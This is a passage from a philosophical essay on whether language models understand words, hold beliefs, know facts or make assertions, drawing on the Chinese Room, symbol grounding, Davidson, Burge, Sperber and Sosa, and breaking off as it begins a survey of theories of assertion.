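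Brian Weatherson and Adam Sennett reply that the traveller does know what the word means. They imagine two men who bet on whether he knows it and then learn the whole story. It seems to them that the man who bet that he does should win. Green doesn't share this intuition, because he thinks it would make any true belief count as knowledge. He argues instead that the traveller doesn't understand the word either, at least not yet.

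Green compares the word to a gadget that he wins in a raffle without knowing what it is for. On a pure guess, he decides to attach it to the power meter on his bicycle, which is where it belongs. Green says that before he tried it out, he neither knew nor understood its function, even though he was already disposed to use it correctly. In another version, he finds a slip of paper telling him to attach the gadget to his power meter. He understands what to do with the gadget if the manufacturer put the slip there. But if it came from Pettit's senile man, who leaves one with every gadget he can find, Green is disposed to do the same thing without understanding. A disposition to use something correctly is therefore not enough for understanding. Green accepts that one or two ordinary conversations would give the traveller the confirmation he needs.

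The gadget comparison is less convincing than it looks. Green asks whether someone understood *what its function was*, and "understands what" usually reports knowledge of a fact, so we should expect luck to undermine it. But the question about the traveller is whether he understands a *word*. When someone first calls "Die Krankenschwester kommt!" and the traveller looks up for a nurse, Green has to say that he interpreted the sentence correctly without understanding it, which is a strange, though not absurd, way to describe him.

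Pettit's example gives the ability account some support, but it helps a critic of Searle less than one might hope. The old man tells the traveller which English word translates the German one, and this helps only because the traveller already understands "nurse". If the old man had offered another unfamiliar German word instead, the traveller would have been no better off, however reliable the old man was.

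### The regress argument

The traveller's dependence on "nurse" raises the question of how anyone understands the words that explain other words. Suppose that all understanding worked through stated meanings:

1. To understand a symbol is to know a statement of what it means.
2. Every such statement consists of further symbols.
3. Nobody knows what a statement says without understanding the symbols in it.

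This leads to the same kind of regress as the idea that every state gets its content from its owner's knowledge of what it means. The chain of definitions either goes on for ever or comes back to where it started, and either way nobody would understand anything. But people do understand words, so the first premise must be false as a general account. At least some understanding doesn't consist in knowing a statement.

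Tacit knowledge avoids the regress only if speakers can use their inner rules without interpreting them. If a woman had to understand the code in which her brain stored the rules of English, she would need further rules for that code, and so on. Treating understanding as an ability avoids the regress more easily, because people can learn an ability such as whistling without first learning any statement about it.

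The regress also weakens the common complaint that, at bottom, language models only predict the next word. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, points out that at bottom human beings only fire neurons, yet almost everyone agrees that this somehow yields meaning. No neuron knows what "nurse" means, and if understanding has to rest on processes that involve no understanding, we can't object to a program merely because its basic steps involve none. This does not show that the program's steps are the right kind to produce understanding.

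What stops the regress is a separate question. Perhaps a rich enough set of abilities with words could stop it by itself, or perhaps some words have to be connected with things.

### Relating words to words and words to things

The philosopher Diego Marconi divided the ability to use words in this way. *Inferential* competence is the ability to relate words to other words. People use it to infer that someone who bought a car bought a vehicle, or to see that "buy" and "purchase" mean the same thing. *Referential* competence is the ability to relate words to the world, as when someone picks out the cars in a street or names the thing she is looking at.

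People can be much better at describing what a word refers to than at recognizing it, or the reverse. Hilary Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, though he knew both were trees that lose their leaves in autumn. A toddler may reliably point at dogs without being able to say that a dog is an animal.

Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, and a model trained only on text has the same difficulty with nearly everything. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, applies Marconi's division to language models. He argues that denying them inferential competence is odd, since they match or exceed people at tasks such as recognising synonyms, completing analogies and judging whether one sentence follows from another. But a text-only model has no way of picking a strawberry out of a bowl of fruit, even if it can say what strawberries taste like, how to grow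 them and who sells them at Wimbledon.

Søgaard suspects that even people who deny that models have any semantics, including Searle, mean only that models lack the referential half. This seems wrong about Searle. The man in the room can follow rules that take him from the Chinese for "hamburger" to the Chinese for "food", so from outside he has inferential competence in Chinese, but for Searle these are only relations between shapes.

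Søgaard also argues that text gives a model something close to referential competence. A model represents each word by a list of numbers, which we can think of as a position on a map with many dimensions, where words with similar uses lie close together. Researchers have found that the maps of different languages have similar shapes, so they can lay a map of English over one of German and read off a dictionary without giving the computer any example translations. The maps also resemble those that image-recognition systems produce from pictures. Søgaard argues that this would not have been possible if models had learned only how words relate to one another.

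These results bear on the problem of the Othello board, which looks the same to a model when rotated by half a turn. If a language were that symmetrical, there would be several equally good ways to align one map with another. The success of the alignment suggests that the relations among words narrow down what they could stand for much more than the relations among Othello moves do. But the researchers, not the models, have both maps and align them. A man with an accurate map of an unnamed town can't point to its railway station until someone takes him to the town. Søgaard calls what the models have *weak* referential semantics, because it relates words to other representations of the world and not to the world itself.

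How much referential competence someone needs depends on the word. Hardly anyone could recognise a quark, and there is nothing to point at for "although". Hauser's example of a blind person who knows that fire engines are red shows that someone can understand even a colour word without recognising the colour by sight. But a blind person can relate thousands of other words to things she touches, hears and does. It is much less clear that someone could know what words mean if she couldn't relate any of them to anything except other words.

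### The dictionary, the robot and the octopus

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain it with his example of a learner who has only a dictionary, and so can only go from one set of symbols to another and eventually back again. Grounding is the connection that lets the learner out of this circle, and Harnad looked for it in perception.

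Critics of Searle had already suggested something similar in 1980. They said that if the trouble is that the program never encounters a hamburger, the computer could be put in a robot with a camera and arms so that it can find one. Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot. Unknown to him, some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's arms, but he still learns no Chinese. As *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* puts his point, the sensors supply "just more Chinese". Searle added that the critics' suggestion concedes something to him, because it drops the claim that a program alone is enough for understanding.

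Searle was right about the concession, given how he defined strong AI. But his answer shows only that he, as the man inside the robot, would not learn what the symbols mean, and the robot still might. The robot can fetch a hamburger when someone asks for one in Chinese, and can complain in Chinese when it finds a pizza instead. It has both halves of Marconi's competence, although the man inside has neither in any sense he could recognise. The optic nerve also sends the brain only electrical pulses. If "just more Chinese" were a good objection to every sensor signal, it would be an objection to human sight too, unless brains do something with their signals that a program could not. Searle believed they do, but the robot story gives no reason to think so.

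Engineers have since built such robots. In 2008 Luc Steels declared the grounding problem solved, citing robots that moved about without remote control and used symbols to communicate about their surroundings. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* objects that the programmers had decided in advance what would count as successful communication, so the success was theirs rather than the robots'. Children don't choose what counts as talking correctly either. The difference may be that children want things and words help them get them. The same article distinguishes an easy problem of grounding, how to explain and reproduce what meaning does, from a hard one, how physical processes give rise to meaning at all. It argues that the hard problem includes the conscious experience of understanding, which robotics does not address.

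The dispute returned when models trained only on text, with no robot body, began to write fluently. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it spots patterns so well that it eventually cuts the cable and answers one islander in place of the other. It manages small talk, but when a bear attacks the islander and she asks how to defend herself with only some sticks, the octopus cannot help because it has never encountered a bear or a stick. Bender and Koller concluded that nobody can learn meaning from the form of language alone, because form lacks the necessary connection to the world.

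The story's prediction has not held up. Current models give sensible advice about bears and sticks, because people have written a great deal about both and the models have learned from far more text than two islanders would exchange. But the story's argument about meaning does not depend on the prediction. An octopus that had read everything ever written about bears would know what to say to the islander, and Bender and Koller could still deny that it knew what "bear" meant. The story would then be another version of the Chinese Room argument, however, and would give no new reason for the denial.

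### Can relations among symbols be enough?

Rapaport has argued for decades that a system can come to understand some of its symbols simply by mastering how they relate to one another, which would stop the regress. When a woman sees a hamburger, the hamburger causes an internal state in her, and she connects the word with that state. From the mind's own point of view, then, the relation between a word and what it means is a relation between two internal items, much like the relation between two words. Rapaport uses "syntax" for all relations among a system's own symbols, not only for grammar, so he calls his position *syntactic semantics*.

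This directly contradicts Searle's third premise, that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, though partly because Rapaport uses "syntax" so broadly. It is also limited, because his account of the woman depends on her having two kinds of internal item, those for words and those that hamburgers cause, and a text-only model has only the first kind. Rapaport writes that language models process natural language, but that it is not at all clear that they understand it.

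According to Millière and Buckner, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill go further and suggest that the relations among concepts that a model picks up from text may be enough for meaning. They point to "justice" and "perpetual motion machine", which mean something without referring to any obvious thing. This is true, but someone who understands "perpetual motion machine" normally also understands "machine", and has probably seen one. Millière and Buckner mention a further problem. If a word's meaning depends on its relations to all the others, any change anywhere seems to change every meaning. Ned Block, who developed this kind of theory, also thought that the relations had to run from sensory inputs to behaviour, and text-only models don't have such relations in any straightforward way.

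Many philosophers think that a word can refer to something even if its user cannot recognise or describe the thing. People today can refer to Napoleon because they learned the name from others, in a chain that leads back to him. A language model may also stand at the end of such a chain, since people in that chain wrote the texts it learned from. This would explain how the model's words could have meaning, but it would not show that the model *knows* what they mean. Someone who recites a line of Latin from memory may utter words that refer to Caesar without knowing what the line means.

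### Models that take images and use tools

Many models now learn from pictures as well as text, so the comparison with a dictionary no longer fits them. A dictionary leads only to other words, but such a model can relate the word "strawberry" to a new photograph of strawberries. This is referential competence, though only with pictures. Chen and colleagues note that people connect these models to the world, because people took the photographs and wrote the captions. They also mention systems that use external tools, which gives those systems more direct contact with the things they write about. Such a system can delete a file by writing a command, and if the command is wrong, it can read the error message and try another. Its competence with words like "file" and "delete" may be as complete as a programmer's.

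Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, argues that pictures make no difference to whether a system understands language. In her view, a system understands language only if the meanings of its states explain why it works as it does. She thinks language models work as they do because of statistics about which words occur near which others. These statistics happen to match facts about meaning because the people who wrote the texts knew what they meant. She extends this argument to systems such as DALL-E, which produces images from descriptions, because they rely on statistics about which images go with which captions.

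Her requirement is reasonable, but in applying it she moves too quickly from how a system learned to what it now does. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. A system trained to predict text may still have developed abilities that "predicting text" doesn't describe. Researchers have to examine a model to find out whether meaning explains what it does, and the experiment in which they swapped Texas for California is some evidence that meaning can. The contrast is also less sharp for pictures. If a model has learned which features of photographs go with the word "strawberry", and these are the features of strawberries, the statistics it tracks concern the fruit as well as the word.

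None of this would change Searle's mind, since the code for a photograph is just "more Chinese", like the signal from a robot's camera. It was natural to explain the room's lack of understanding by saying that its symbols never connect with hamburgers, and many people found the argument persuasive for that reason. But that explanation doesn't apply to a machine that can recognise a hamburger in a photograph and order one online, so Searle would have to say that the machine lacks something else.

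### Naming the system, the target and the relation

The dispute so far has been about which sense of "understand" is meant in the question "does it understand?" Chen and colleagues think the question more often leaves out other details. They propose that anyone who asks it should say which *system* is supposed to understand, what the *target* of its understanding is, and what *relation* between the two would count as understanding.

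The system might be language models in general, a particular trained model, that model with internet access, or the model and its user together. Searle and his critics disagreed about which system to consider, since he spoke of the man and they spoke of the man with his rules and paper. The target might be English grammar, the word "strawberry", falling objects or a patient, and a system can understand one of these and not another. Chen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of account of the relation between system and target. On *model-based* accounts, understanding consists in having the right internal representations or procedures, and on *ability-based* accounts, it consists in performing well. Either kind can add a requirement about the system's history or conscious experience.

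They illustrate the choice with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP contains a table of measurements. EQUATION calculates the distance *d* from the time *t* with the formula *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. Someone who thinks understanding consists in the test score will say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Someone with a model-based account will prefer EQUATION, because it represents how distance depends on time. An ability-based account can also favour EQUATION, if the relevant ability includes handling times that are not in the table. People who hold different accounts may agree on every fact about the programs and still disagree about which one understands.

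Pettit's dispute with Green has the same form. They agree on what the traveller can do and how he learned it. Green in effect also requires that the ability come from a reliable source or from practice, and Pettit does not. Chen and colleagues give an example that makes a requirement about history attractive. An AI therapist has learned about a patient called Alex from their conversations. Another Alex, whom it has never met, is so similar that talking to her would have left it in exactly the same internal state. The AI seems to understand only the first Alex. Søgaard has the opposite intuition, and uses it against theories on which a model's words refer to things only if the model has learned from human feedback. On such theories, two identical copies of a model could differ in what they understand merely because of their pasts, which he finds absurd. Perhaps both intuitions are right, but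 about different kinds of understanding. Understanding a particular person may require having dealt with her, even if understanding a common noun requires no such history.

The framework also gives a simple account of the phone that understands spoken commands without knowing what any of the words mean, a case that seemed to favour two senses of "understand". If the phone understands which action the user wants but doesn't know the meanings of the words, the description can be true without any change of sense. The sister who understands spoken Greek understands the language itself, so it is a contradiction to add that she doesn't know what the words mean. Version B predicts this difference between the phone and the sister.

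But naming the target doesn't settle every case, because two people can agree that they are asking about a particular model and the word "love" and still disagree about whether the model understands it. Chen and colleagues quote the philosopher Stephen Turner on a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is, meaning that the girl hasn't yet had certain experiences. By this standard, someone could know a word's dictionary meaning and still not understand the word. Chen and colleagues don't try to say which relation is correct, and they accept that "understanding" may have several senses. Their proposal is therefore an alternative to this particular pair of senses more than to the idea of multiple senses.

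For "understand", Marconi's division is still more useful than a split into two senses. The split would make us ask whether a text-only model satisfies the meaning-requiring sense, as though knowing what a word means were all or nothing. If we use Marconi's division and specify what is being understood, we can say that the model is very good at relating "elm" to other words but cannot recognise an elm. Putnam couldn't either, and nobody concludes that he didn't know what the word meant. Unlike the model, though, he could have walked up to a tree and asked someone whether it was an elm.

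## Thinking, believing and knowing without knowing what words mean

A baby can expect milk without knowing what the word "milk" means, because the expectation is about milk, not the word. If version B is right and beliefs can also be held without knowing what words mean, a critic of Searle can concede that the Chinese room does not understand Chinese and still ask whether it has beliefs.

Dogs are the most familiar example. The philosopher Norman Malcolm described one that chases a neighbour's cat towards an oak tree. The cat swerves and runs up a maple instead, but the dog doesn't see this and barks up into the oak. Most people would say the dog believes that the cat is in the oak, and a popular theory of belief supports them. *AI Wellbeing* quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who says that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires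 if that belief and your other beliefs were true. The dog wants the cat, and staying by the oak would help it catch the cat if the cat were there, so on this theory the dog has the belief whether or not it knows any words.

To learn the word "milk", a child has to notice that adults use it when there is milk around, and it is hard to see how she could notice this if she had no thoughts before she had words.

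### Davidson's argument that thought requires speech

Davidson disagreed. In "Thought and Talk" (1975; Portuguese translation *Pensamento e Fala*, 2013), he argued that a creature cannot have thoughts unless it interprets the speech of another, though he allowed that people have some thoughts they can't find words for. His position may seem surprising, since he was an interpretivist and attributing beliefs to dogs makes good sense of what they do.

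He began with how finely we distinguish one thought from another. We say that a dog knows its master is home. But if the master is Mr Smith, who is also the president of a bank, we have no idea how to decide whether the dog knows that Mr Smith is home or that the president of the bank is home. We could decide this for a person, because someone can believe that Mr Smith is home without believing that the president of the bank is, and we can tell from what she says.

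Davidson admitted that this was not an argument, and it seems to show only that English sentences fit a dog's thoughts badly. A sketch map that shows a church north of a river still has content, even if it doesn't show what kind of church it is. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), adds that even if both thought and language have precise content, it doesn't follow that thought requires language. Something other than language might have precise content too.

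Davidson's main argument is more ambitious:

1. A creature that has any thoughts has beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs understands that it could be mistaken, and so has the concept of belief.
3. A creature can have the concept of belief only if it interprets speech.

Conclusion: a creature that has any thoughts interprets speech.

Premise 3 comes from Davidson's account of interpretation. Suppose a man points at an empty chair and says "My hat is there." Either he uses "hat" in an odd way or he is wrong about where his hat is. To work out which, his listener needs the idea that someone can take a sentence to be true when it is false. Davidson thought that we acquire the concept of belief to explain this gap between what people take to be true and what is true.

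Davidson later defended premise 2 by appealing to surprise. A man who thinks he has a coin in his pocket, and finds the pocket empty, is surprised because he realises that what he believed was false. Davidson thought that nobody could have beliefs without being capable of such surprise, and that such surprise requires a belief about a belief.

Roskies replies that "the concept of belief" can mean several things, and that no single meaning makes all the premises true. It might mean the understanding that psychologists test with a story about false belief. A child watches a puppet put chocolate in a box and leave, and then sees someone move the chocolate to a drawer. Asked where the puppet will look for it, most children under four say the drawer. Yet children of two and three say things like "I want the green monkey!", and nobody doubts that they want and believe things. So on this meaning,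 premise 2 is false. Some psychologists think that tests without words show that infants understand false belief long before they can talk. If these psychologists are right, premise 3 is false instead.

"The concept of belief" might also mean something weaker, a grasp that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. Davidson's appeal to surprise suggests that he meant this. But creatures without language seem capable of surprise. In 1992 the psychologist Karen Wynn showed five-month-old babies a doll, hid it behind a screen, and let them see a hand add another doll. When she removed the screen, the babies looked longer if there was only one doll than if there were two. Psychologists have found similar reactions in monkeys.

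If Roskies is right, Davidson's argument seems sound only because its central phrase changes meaning partway through. Defenders of version A attribute the same fallacy to Searle.

The experiments are not decisive, though. Davidson distinguished being surprised from being startled, and a baby who stares at a missing doll may have noticed that something is wrong without thinking about its own earlier belief. But if surprise requires thinking about an earlier belief, it is no longer obvious that every believer is capable of it. The paper *awareness of belief* raises a similar doubt with the case of Tom, who thinks that it isn't raining and is aware that Molly thinks it is. Philosophers disagree about whether Tom must understand that either he or Molly is wrong. If he need not, then thinking about beliefs does not require the idea of error, and surely having them doesn't either.

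Premise 2 is the weakest part of the argument. A belief must be able to be false, but the believer doesn't have to know this. Malcolm's dog can make an error and correct it without having the concept of an error. It is mistaken about where the cat is, but if it sees the cat in the maple, it will run there.

Even if Davidson were right, he would not have shown that "thinks" has a sense that requires knowing what words mean. He held that a thinker must interpret some speech, but not that it must know words for each of its thoughts. His conclusion would still rule out version B's best examples, so a defender of version B must answer it.

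### Symbols that nobody reads

Jerry Fodor thought that even people have thoughts whose symbols they don't understand. On his view, to learn what a word means, someone has to form a hypothesis, such as that "Hund" applies to dogs, and check it against what speakers do. She must form the hypothesis in some medium, and if that were another language she had learned, she would have needed a further one to learn it in. Fodor concluded that people must think in an inner code they never learned.

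Suppose Fodor was right and a dog has such a code too. When its bowl clatters, it forms an inner sentence that represents dinner as coming. Its inner sentences are the form its beliefs take, but it has no beliefs about them, so it does not know what this sentence means. As Roskies notes, Fodor's theory requires a believer to have an inner language but not to speak or understand a public one, so animals could have beliefs without language in Davidson's sense.

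In the Chinese Room, Searle put a person where the machinery should be, though no person does that job in the brain. A person who handles symbols could know what they mean, so his ignorance looks like a defect.

The theory only partly supports Searle's critics. Fodor agreed with Searle that running a program is not enough to give symbols content. He thought the symbols also needed the right causal connections with the world, as the dog's inner symbol for dinner might have with dinners. Many philosophers reject the inner code altogether, but version B doesn't need it to exist. If the theory is even coherent, then the idea of a state with content does not include an owner who knows what its symbols mean.

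### Beliefs that people only half understand

Adult speakers don't fully understand all the words they use to express their beliefs. Tyler Burge based a famous argument on this in 1979. In his example, a man has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it, for instance that it is painful and that he has it in his wrists and fingers. He tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the man accepts this and starts to wonder what is wrong with his leg.

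Burge argued that the man believed he had arthritis in his thigh, although he did not fully know what "arthritis" meant. That was the belief the doctor corrected. Burge then imagined that the man had grown up with the same body and experiences in a community where doctors also used "arthritis" for certain pains in the thigh. There the same words would have expressed a different belief, which might have been true. So what the man believes depends partly on how other people use the word.

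*Two Concepts of Belief* (1999) distinguishes two ways of reporting beliefs. Sometimes we report what a person in fact believes, even if it goes beyond what she is conscious of or could work out. At other times we try to reproduce the way she herself thinks of it, so that she would accept our report if she knew our language. On the first kind of report, Burge's patient believes that he has arthritis in his thigh. On the second, we might have to say that he thinks his thigh has the painful condition he has had in his hands. Both kinds of report attribute a belief to him, and neither uses "believe" in a sense that requires knowing what the words mean. The second kind tries to capture his point of view, as a careful observer might also want to do for a dog.

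The anthropologist Dan Sperber examined people who understand even less. His *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs* (1997) compares the word "belief" with "jade", which covers two minerals that look alike but differ in chemical structure. *Intuitive* beliefs work like entries in a database. When a mouse stores the information that a cat is approaching, it runs without having to consider where the information came from. People have intuitive beliefs too, but they can also represent other people's words and thoughts. This lets them have *reflective* beliefs, which a person holds because of another belief about them, for instance that a good teacher said them or that there is a proof.

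Sperber gives the example of Lisa, a girl who hears her science teacher say that there are millions of suns in the universe. Until then she thought "Sun" was the name of one thing. She can't store what the teacher said as a plain fact, because she has no general idea of a sun. But she can store the fact that the teacher said it, and that there are millions of "suns", whatever the teacher means by the word. She will repeat the sentence and draw some conclusions from it, such as that there are many of these things.

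A boy called Bob understands less. When his Sunday school teacher tells him that the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost are one, he has only the vaguest idea of what that might mean. Sperber thinks that in the ordinary sense both children believe what they heard. If belief required proper understanding, nobody could believe in a holy mystery, since no human being can understand one. In a later piece, *Believing Maurice Bloch on doubting, doubting him on believing*, he adds that people always hold half-understood ideas reflectively, and mainly because they trust the source.

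The philosopher François Recanati, replying to Sperber in the same journal, denied that such beliefs are a special kind or have indefinite content. In his view, Bob defers to his teacher, so his thought has whatever content the words have for her, even though he doesn't know what that is. This account works well for Lisa, whose teacher knows what a sun is, and for Burge's patient, who defers to doctors. It works less well for a mystery, because Bob's teacher may not understand it any better than he does, and then it is unclear who supplies the content.

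There are therefore two ways to believe something without knowing what the words for it mean. A dog's belief about dinner doesn't involve words, so the dog has none to misunderstand. Lisa, Bob and the patient have beliefs that depend on words, and they can hold these beliefs despite understanding the words poorly because other people understand them better. Sperber leaves open whether we should call an animal's database entries "beliefs".

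### Accepting a sentence and believing what it says

Lisa understands part of what she repeats. Suppose that Maria, who knows no Latin, inherits a farm and a card on which her grandmother wrote *Aqua in puteo venenata est*, which means that the water in the well is poisoned. Maria doesn't understand any of it, but she is certain that the sentence is true because her grandmother never wrote down anything false.

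Maria drinks from the well every day and gives the water to her children. If someone asked her whether it was safe, she would say yes. She clearly does not believe that the water is poisoned, although she is certain that a sentence which says so is true. She is missing a premise:

1. The sentence *Aqua in puteo venenata est* is true.
2. It means that the water in the well is poisoned.

Conclusion: the water in the well is poisoned.

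Until a neighbour tells her what the sentence means, she can infer only things about the sentence, such as that anyone who contradicts it is wrong. After that, she will draw the conclusion and stop drinking.

Her dog might have the opposite combination. It once got sick after drinking from the well, and now it refuses the water. The dog has no opinion about any sentence, but it seems to believe, roughly, that the water is bad. So accepting that a sentence is true and believing what it says can each occur without the other.

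Davidson used a similar distinction, but from the listener's point of view. He noticed that we can tell a speaker holds a sentence true before we know what he means by it, and he made this the starting point for interpreting a foreign language. In Maria's case, the person who accepts the sentence is the one who does not know its meaning.

Maria is a problem for an unlimited version of Recanati's idea. If deferring to someone were enough to give a thought its content, Maria would believe that the water is poisoned, because that is what the words meant to her grandmother. The natural solution is that people can borrow content only for words they already partly understand. Burge's patient knows a lot about arthritis, and Lisa knows that suns are something like the Sun. Sperber draws the same contrast when he says that Lisa isn't merely repeating words she doesn't understand, as she might repeat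 a Latin formula. There is probably no exact point at which a person understands enough.

### Knowing a fact and knowing that a sentence is true

The same distinction applies to knowledge. Suppose a reliable teacher shows the English sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia" to a woman in Seoul who speaks no English, and tells her only that it is true. She now knows that the sentence is true, but not that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Her brother, who doesn't speak English either, learned that fact at school in Korean. He knows it, but he doesn't know whether the English sentence is true.

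"Know" has the same sense throughout this example, but the sister knows a fact about a sentence and the brother knows a fact about a city, as version B predicts. A critic of Searle can therefore say that people need to know what a sentence means to infer the fact from the truth of the sentence, but not to know the fact by some other route.

The philosopher Ernest Sosa distinguished two levels of knowledge that may look like the functional and meaning-requiring senses of "know". He compared a belief to an archer's shot, which is *apt* if it hits the target because of the archer's skill rather than by luck. A belief is apt if it is true because of the believer's competence, such as her good eyesight, and Sosa called apt belief *animal* knowledge. Someone has *reflective* knowledge if she also has an apt belief that her belief is apt. A driver who sees a red light has animal knowledge of its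 colour. If she also has a sound view of how well her eyes work in those conditions, she has reflective knowledge too.

But reflective knowledge adds a view of one's own reliability, not knowledge of what any word means. Maria knows that the Latin sentence is true and has excellent reasons to trust her source, so her knowledge of its truth may well be reflective, yet she does not know the fact it states. Her dog has no view of its own reliability but may have animal knowledge that the water is bad. Sosa's distinction does offer a critic of Searle a respectable kind of knowledge that does not depend on thinking about one's own thoughts. If Sosa was right, an animal or machine that cannot justify its beliefs could still know things, provided it has beliefs and they are true because of its competence.

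### Does a language model know about Canberra?

When a language model writes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, its state isn't tied to one string of words as the sister's is, and in this respect it is more like the brother. The sister can do almost nothing with the sentence. She can't translate it, and she won't know which city to fly to if she has business with the Australian parliament. A model can usually give the same answer in French, or advise someone with that business to fly to Canberra and not to Sydney.

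The sentences that a model accepts can also guide a long series of actions. *AI Wellbeing* describes a 2023 experiment in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues built a simulated town called Smallville and filled it with language agents. One agent's written description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident of the town, invited them, asked what they would like to do there, and worked their suggestions into its plans. *AI Wellbeing* suggests that the best candidate for an agent's belief is a sentence in the file that records its memories. Unlike the agent's sentences, the one Maria has stored does not affect what she does with the water.

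Searle could answer by giving Maria a rule book for choosing which Latin sentences to write in reply to others, based on the sentences on her cards. When someone asks her in Latin whether to drink the water, she looks up the reply, writes *noli bibere* ("don't drink"), and then pours herself a glass. Her answers are now as good as a model's, but she still doesn't believe that the water is poisoned.

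This is the Chinese Room again, with a detail that makes the man's situation clearer. We can tell that Maria lacks the belief because her Latin answers conflict with what she does. A model that only writes has no other behaviour to compare with its answers, so we can't tell in this way whether it has the belief. We can observe more if the model uses tools. An agent that writes that Canberra is the capital, and then books a flight there for someone who has to appear before parliament, is behaving as the brother would, though it books the flight by producing more text.

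Believing that a sentence is true requires the idea of a sentence and the idea of truth. The sister has these ideas, but Sperber's mouse doesn't. So someone who plays down what the model knows by saying that, like the sister, it knows only which sentences are true is crediting it with a reflective belief, which is more sophisticated than anything the mouse has. A sceptic would do better to say that the model has no beliefs at all, or that its states represent only which words go with which.

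### The dog can see its dinner

The comparison with animals faces a serious objection. A dog can have thoughts about the world without words because it encounters the world directly. Its expectation is about dinner because it has seen, smelled and eaten dinner. A model trained only on text has encountered only words, and if it doesn't know what they mean, nothing else seems able to give its states content. So even if a dog can have thoughts without knowing what words mean, it doesn't follow that a system can get thoughts from words whose meaning it doesn't know. Maria, for example, had only words to go on, and she learned nothing about the well from the card.

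*Understanding Without Knowledge*, a blog post by lukstafi with text written by the language model Claude Opus 4.6, makes a related objection about knowledge. It grants that language models have genuine understanding but denies that they know anything. The post argues that perception keeps correcting what a living creature thinks, whereas a model relies on what people perceived before they wrote its training texts, and nothing updates this as the world changes. Having been written by a model gives the post no special authority, and its conclusion is too strong. A prisoner who has had no news for ten years may not know who the prime minister of Australia is, but he still knows that Canberra is the capital. The objection about content is more serious, because the prisoner learned to think about cities by living in one, which a model has not done.

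A defender of the comparison can first limit the objection to models that have only text. A system that also takes in photographs, or acts through tools and receives the results, has some contact with things themselves, not only descriptions of them, and the post acknowledges that tools provide narrow channels of this kind. For such a system, the objection is only that it has too little contact. But the original objection still applies to any model that has only text, and to any subject on which photographs and tools don't help.

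Some thoughts may not need perception. Nobody has seen the number seven, and a blind mathematician may know as much about primes as a sighted one. A state seems to stand for seven mostly because of how it combines with other states in counting and adding. The small network that learned to add by combining rotations came close to having such states, although it had never seen seven of anything. So a text-only model might have thoughts about arithmetic even if it has none about things we perceive, such as dinner. This reply helps defend the claim that programs can think at all, but it doesn't help show that they can have thoughts about Canberra.

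If Burge's patient can have a belief about arthritis because doctors understand the word, perhaps a model can have beliefs about Canberra because Australians understand that word. But the patient knows a lot about arthritis from his own aching hands. He also intends to use the word as doctors do, so he accepts the doctor's correction. Training adjusts a model's use of words to match other people's, but this is not the same as intending to speak as they do, unless we have already granted that the model has intentions.

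The most promising reply is that words can affect a system in two ways. The system can learn something by understanding them, as Maria would from her card if she read Latin. Words can also be signals that vary with how things are, and a signal can give a creature information without the creature knowing what it means. Suppose a shepherd whistles in a certain way when a sheep has strayed behind the hill, and his dog has learned to run round the hill and fetch it. The dog doesn't know that the whistle means anything, but the whistle alone leads it to expect a sheep there. For a text-trained model, sentences about Canberra might be signals of this kind. People mostly write that parliament sits there because it does, and the model's states might come to track such facts just as they track the board in a board game.

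The sheepdog, however, has seen sheep, so it learns from the whistle only where to apply an idea it already has. The model has not seen Canberra, so it would have to acquire the idea from the signals themselves. A single signal could not provide it, and neither can Maria's card, however often she reads it. A vast number of signals might, if they varied together in a pattern matching the pattern of the facts, because that would rule out most of the other things they could be about. Whether it would rule out enough of them depends on what gives states their content, and the sheepdog example does not help a defender answer that question.

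## Asserting something without knowing what the words mean

Unlike a belief, which can stay private, an assertion is a public act. A woman who tells her neighbours that the well water is bad gives them a reason to stop drinking it, and they can blame her if she is wrong. So for "assert" we have to ask what a speaker does with her words, as well as what she thinks and whether she knows what the words mean.

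### A parrot and a spokesman

Suppose a parrot has learned the sentence "The factory will close in March" from the radio. Henrik, the spokesman for a Danish company, reads out the same sentence in Hungarian to reporters in Budapest. He knows no Hungarian, so a colleague has spelled out the sounds for him. His head office has told him only that the statement is true and that he should read it.

Both sentences have a meaning in their languages, and neither speaker knows it. The cases differ in whether the speaker asserts it. The reporters will write that the company has announced the closure, but nobody would say that the parrot had announced anything. If the factory stays open, the reporters can complain to Henrik, and he will have to explain the statement or withdraw it.

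Henrik agreed to speak for the company, and he vouched for the sentence by reading it out. This counts against the view that only the company makes the assertion and he is its mouthpiece. He accepts the sentence as true without believing what it says, as Maria does with her grandmother's Latin card, but he has also put it forward in public.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a milder case. Sita overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in the window, but she can't tell whether the speaker meant the animal or the sports equipment. When someone asks her about it, she answers, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that the first speaker's intentions determine what Sita has reported, and that she plausibly doesn't know the literal content of her own report. They think such cases are rare. But if they are right about this one, people can sometimes say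 things without knowing exactly what they have said.

Henrik doesn't fit either sense very well. He doesn't assert-m that the factory will close, because he doesn't know what the words mean, and he doesn't clearly assert-f it, because no state of his carries information about the factory. If he still asserts it, that is because of his position and what he has taken responsibility for.

### What an assertion requires

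The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) lists six views of assertion. The most discussed is that assertion is the speech act governed by a certain rule, perhaps that one should assert only what one knows. Another is that the word "assertion" doesn't correspond to any single interesting kind of act. The most useful contrast for Henrik's case is between accounts based on the speaker's intentions and accounts based on her commitments.

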